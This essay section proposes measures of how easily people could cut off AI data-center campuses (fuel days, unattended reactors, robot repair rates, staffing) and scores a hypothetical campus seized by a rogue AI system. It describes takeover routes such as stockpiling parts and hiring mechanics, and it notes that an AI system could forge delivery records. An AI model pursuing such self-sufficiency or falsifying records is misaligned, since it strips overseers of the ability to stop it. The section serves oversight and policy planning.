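### What to measure

Better measurements could settle some of these questions long before the forecast dates. Cotra would like a map of the AI supply chain and graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how quickly factories are making humanoids. If hands remained poor, she would ask whether $100 million could buy a great one. If it could, the obstacle would be money, not knowledge. Lee would watch the number of robots and what they can do, but above all their cost and how easily people can repair them.

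The table lists measures for each lever, based on these ideas. There are no agreed thresholds, so the changes in the fourth column are rough judgments.

| Lever | Measure | Latest known value | Change that would signal lost leverage | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Share of AI computing that can run islanded | Unmeasured; the nearest figure is 4.9 GW of on-site gas power at US data centers in November 2026 | A tenth of all AI computing can run at full load without the grid | Energy agencies, grid operators, satellite analysts |
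| Fuel | Days of fuel held on site at full load | Unmeasured at gas campuses; often 3 to 4 days of diesel at ordinary sites | 30 days at any large campus | Fire and fuel-storage inspectors |
| Reactor crews | Reactors making useful power with no crew on site | None known | One runs for a year, and keeps running after losing contact with its control room | Nuclear regulators |
| Data center technicians | Time a hall runs between human interventions | Unmeasured for large liquid-cooled clusters | Six months | Operators, insurers |
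| Fab workers | Staff and service visits per thousand wafers | 6.5 employees at TSMC in 2024; visits unmeasured | Both fall by half within five years | Chipmakers, equipment makers |
| Robot mechanics | Hours a general-purpose robot works between repairs | Unmeasured in public | Several thousand hours | Robot makers, leasing companies |
| Robot builders | Share of robot production and repair done by robots | Unmeasured | Robots do most of the repairs on one working fleet | Robot makers, factory inspectors |
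| All human labor | Number of people needed | Unmeasured; tens of millions is a guess by Cotra and Lee | Below a million, and far more seriously below ten thousand | Researchers with labor statistics and access to companies |

The best available power figure, 4.9 gigawatts, includes some sites that also use the grid, so it doesn't measure how much power would keep running without it. A plant that normally runs alongside the grid may shut down when the connection fails. Disconnecting a site for a day would test this directly. Fuel is easier to check. To store enough for 30 days, a 1-gigawatt gas campus would need nearly 300,000 cubic meters of liquefied gas, roughly the capacity of two of the largest tanks at an import terminal, and it would need permission to build them.

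No single value for robot repairs marks the danger point, because speed matters as well. Let *T* be the hours a robot works between breakdowns, *r* the hours a person would need to fix it, and *s* how many times slower a robot would be at the same job. The share of the fleet's working time that goes into repairing the fleet is

*s × r ÷ T*.

At the earlier figures of 140 working hours between breakdowns, four hours for a human to make a repair, and robots working at a seventh of human speed, each repair would take a robot 28 hours. The fleet would then spend a fifth of its working time repairing itself. That share would be 2 percent if the robots lasted 1,400 hours between breakdowns, and 100 percent if they lasted only 28. Robot makers could publish all three figures without revealing how their machines work.

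The number of people needed is the hardest measure to collect, since it covers every mine, valve maker and power plant behind the chips. Counting everyone these businesses employ would give far too high a figure, because many work on products that AI doesn't need or could do without for years. Researchers could start with one data center and identify the jobs that, if left undone, would shut it down within a year, then do the same for its suppliers. Cotra frames the question as how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AI systems.

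### Early signs, late signs and press releases

Announcements are the earliest but least reliable signs. Most of the on-site power planned for US data centers and Samsung's unmanned fabs don't exist yet, while some finished plants have attracted almost no attention. Permits, foundations and equipment orders are more reliable because they cost money. Only a record of actual operation shows that people have become less necessary.

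Some early signs would appear in how machines are operated. A robot might replace failed processors in a customer's hall for a month with nobody correcting it. A regulator might let a company run a reactor from another city. An architect might design a data hall with wide aisles, large handles and no loose cables to suit robots with poor dexterity. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots could do most jobs if people gave the world's machines bigger knobs. People could still stop the site after any of these steps, but they would see which kind of leverage was weakening and have a few years to respond.

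Late signs are easier to interpret, but they come when less can be done. If a campus doubled its computing while its technicians left and nobody replaced them, machines would probably be doing the technicians' work. A campus that went a year with no deliveries or visitors would have proved that it can run that long without them, so cutting it off for less than a year would no longer work.

Humanoid production is an early indicator that could overstate or understate progress toward robotic repair work. Fast growth is weak evidence of that progress while most of the robots go to other uses. But Denain and Rivière point out that humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage, even though makers have invested little in automated production lines. If useful robots created strong demand, makers could invest more and sustain the growth. The number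 of humanoids doing paid maintenance would be a better measure, and it appears to be close to zero in late 2026.

### One campus, scored six ways

A single measure can look alarming even when the site is still easy to stop. For example, an AI system might seize a 1-gigawatt campus that runs on pipeline gas, with three days of diesel as backup. If the owner kept the police out, everyone else could instead stop deliveries and persuade the staff to stay home. The campus would then run until the first essential input failed.

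The table scores the campus as it might be today and after adding various combinations of a reactor, repair robots and three years of stored parts. The processor figures follow from a failure rate of 9 percent a year, but the others are assumptions. The reactor can run unattended and is halfway through a ten-year load of fuel. The cooling system lasts 60 days without maintenance, or 180 days if robots can clean filters and stop leaks but have no new pumps to install.

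| Campus | Fuel | Power plant | Cooling | Half the processors | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, as today | 3 days | 300 days | 60 days | 7 years | **3 days** |
| Gas, robots and parts | 3 days | 3 years | 3 years | over 7 years | **3 days** |
| Reactor only | 5 years | 1 year | 60 days | 7 years | **60 days** |
| Reactor and parts | 5 years | 1 year | 60 days | 7 years | **60 days** |
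| Reactor and robots | 5 years | 1 year | 180 days | 7 years | **180 days** |
| Reactor, robots and parts | 5 years | 3 years | 3 years | over 7 years | **3 years** |

If people can keep up the cutoff for one year, it works against the first five versions of the campus but not the last. Robots and spare parts don't help the campus run longer while it depends on a pipeline, and parts don't help a reactor run longer if nobody is there to fit them. With a reactor, robots and parts together, the campus can run for three years instead of 180 days.

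To judge one of these campuses, an official would need to know which input would run out first and how quickly someone could fix that. Averaging the indicators, or counting how many had moved, would lead the official to misjudge every one of them. The fixes take very different amounts of time. A reactor takes years to license and build, and the robots would need months of testing, but a few dozen trucks could deliver three years' worth of pumps, seals and circuit boards, so if those parts were the last thing a campus lacked, people could lose most of their leverage in a week.

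A dozen skilled technicians who stayed loyal to the owner would do the same job as the robots, probably better, so the reactor with stored parts and such a crew might also last three years. An inspector who counted only robots would overlook the crew.

### False alarms

Nearly every indicator in the table has an ordinary explanation. A company stores spare generators because new ones can take half a year to arrive, and it buys robots because technicians are scarce. These indicators measure how hard a site would be to stop, not whether anything is wrong with it.

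A made-up example shows how misleading a warning could be. Suppose there are 500 large AI campuses and a rogue system controls one of them. A warning combines several indicators and goes off at 90 percent of seized campuses but also at 10 percent of normal ones. On average it will go off at 0.9 seized campuses and 49.9 normal ones, so the probability that any given warning is real is

*0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 49.9) = 0.018*,

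or about 2 percent. Shutting down all 51 or so campuses, at $10 billion each, would cost around $510 billion. Sending inspectors at $1 million a visit would cost $51 million. Unless the evidence was very strong or time was very short, an inspection should come first.

Evidence about an AI system's own conduct would help distinguish the rare real case from false alarms. Cotra suggests that any system trying to take over soon would be taking steps toward self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for those steps. An AI system that stockpiled coolant pumps for equipment it didn't own would be more suspicious than the equipment's owner doing the same. An agent that hired its own mechanics or asked for robots its job didn't require would also be suspicious.

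Forecasts can cause false alarms too. After METR's report, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* that superintelligence might arrive in 2027, but worried that some people had begun to treat that as the expected outcome. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence will arrive later, or if it has no fallback in case it does. He also distinguishes between when an AI system gains an ability, when it changes the physical world, and when people's decisions no longer matter. A research breakthrough concerns the first. The physical indicators help mainly with the other two, and may hardly move in the months after a breakthrough.

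### What companies keep private

Companies already have much of the missing data. A data center operator knows when technicians last entered each hall, ASML knows how often its crews visit each fab, and robot makers know which motors fail. These companies have commercial reasons to keep it private, since rivals and customers could judge the equipment by its repair records.

METR's investigation shows how little the public may learn even when a company cooperates. Anthropic gave the investigators deep access, but the published report has large redactions. Outsiders have to trust the investigators' judgment because, according to Cotra, the missing parts include most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, and their reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up.

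Physical indicators such as gas plants and fuel tanks are visible from space, which makes them easier to track than a research team's speed. Repair intervals and staffing are harder to observe from outside, but companies could report them in confidence to a regulator or an insurer, which could then publish totals for the whole industry. Publishing only totals would also be safer, because a list of every site's weakest input would help saboteurs, and a rogue system could use it to decide what to stockpile.

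The figures could become less reliable once they had consequences. If the law required an inspection at 30 days of stored fuel, companies would tend to hold 29. They could also make their staffing look smaller or larger by moving technicians to a contractor. An AI system that managed a campus's records could invent deliveries or visits. Inspectors would therefore need some evidence from outside the site, such as the gas company's meter readings, the parts suppliers' invoices and payroll records from the technicians' agency.

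### What a warning could set off

A warning is most useful when it leaves time for a mild response. If one large campus stored more than 30 days of fuel, a government could require it to hold a shutdown drill and show who else could turn it off. A regulator could license a remotely operated reactor only if the reactor stopped whenever it lost contact with an outside control room. A government could also require that another company store the campus's spare parts off-site, which would undo the fastest upgrade in the campus example at little cost. Governments could impose these conditions much more easily before construction than after, when the owner could argue that it had followed every rule.

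Some people want states to go further and deliberately protect their leverage. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a plan in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", where each side could destroy the other's AI hardware. This arrangement depends on computing staying easy to destroy. Computing spread over many small sites would weaken it, and so would campuses that could recover from an attack using their own reactors, stored parts and robot repair crews. States could use the indicators to check that the arrangement still worked.

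A warning could also raise the risk of an attack. If a government believed that a rival's campuses would be beyond its reach in six months, it might attack now, especially if it thought an AI system there was already out of control. A rival that expected this would have a reason to hide its fuel and parts or to finish its reactor sooner. Shared inspections would reduce that pressure by giving both sides the same numbers. But in November 2026 the two countries with the most AI computing, the United States and China, had barely begun to agree on guardrails of any kind.
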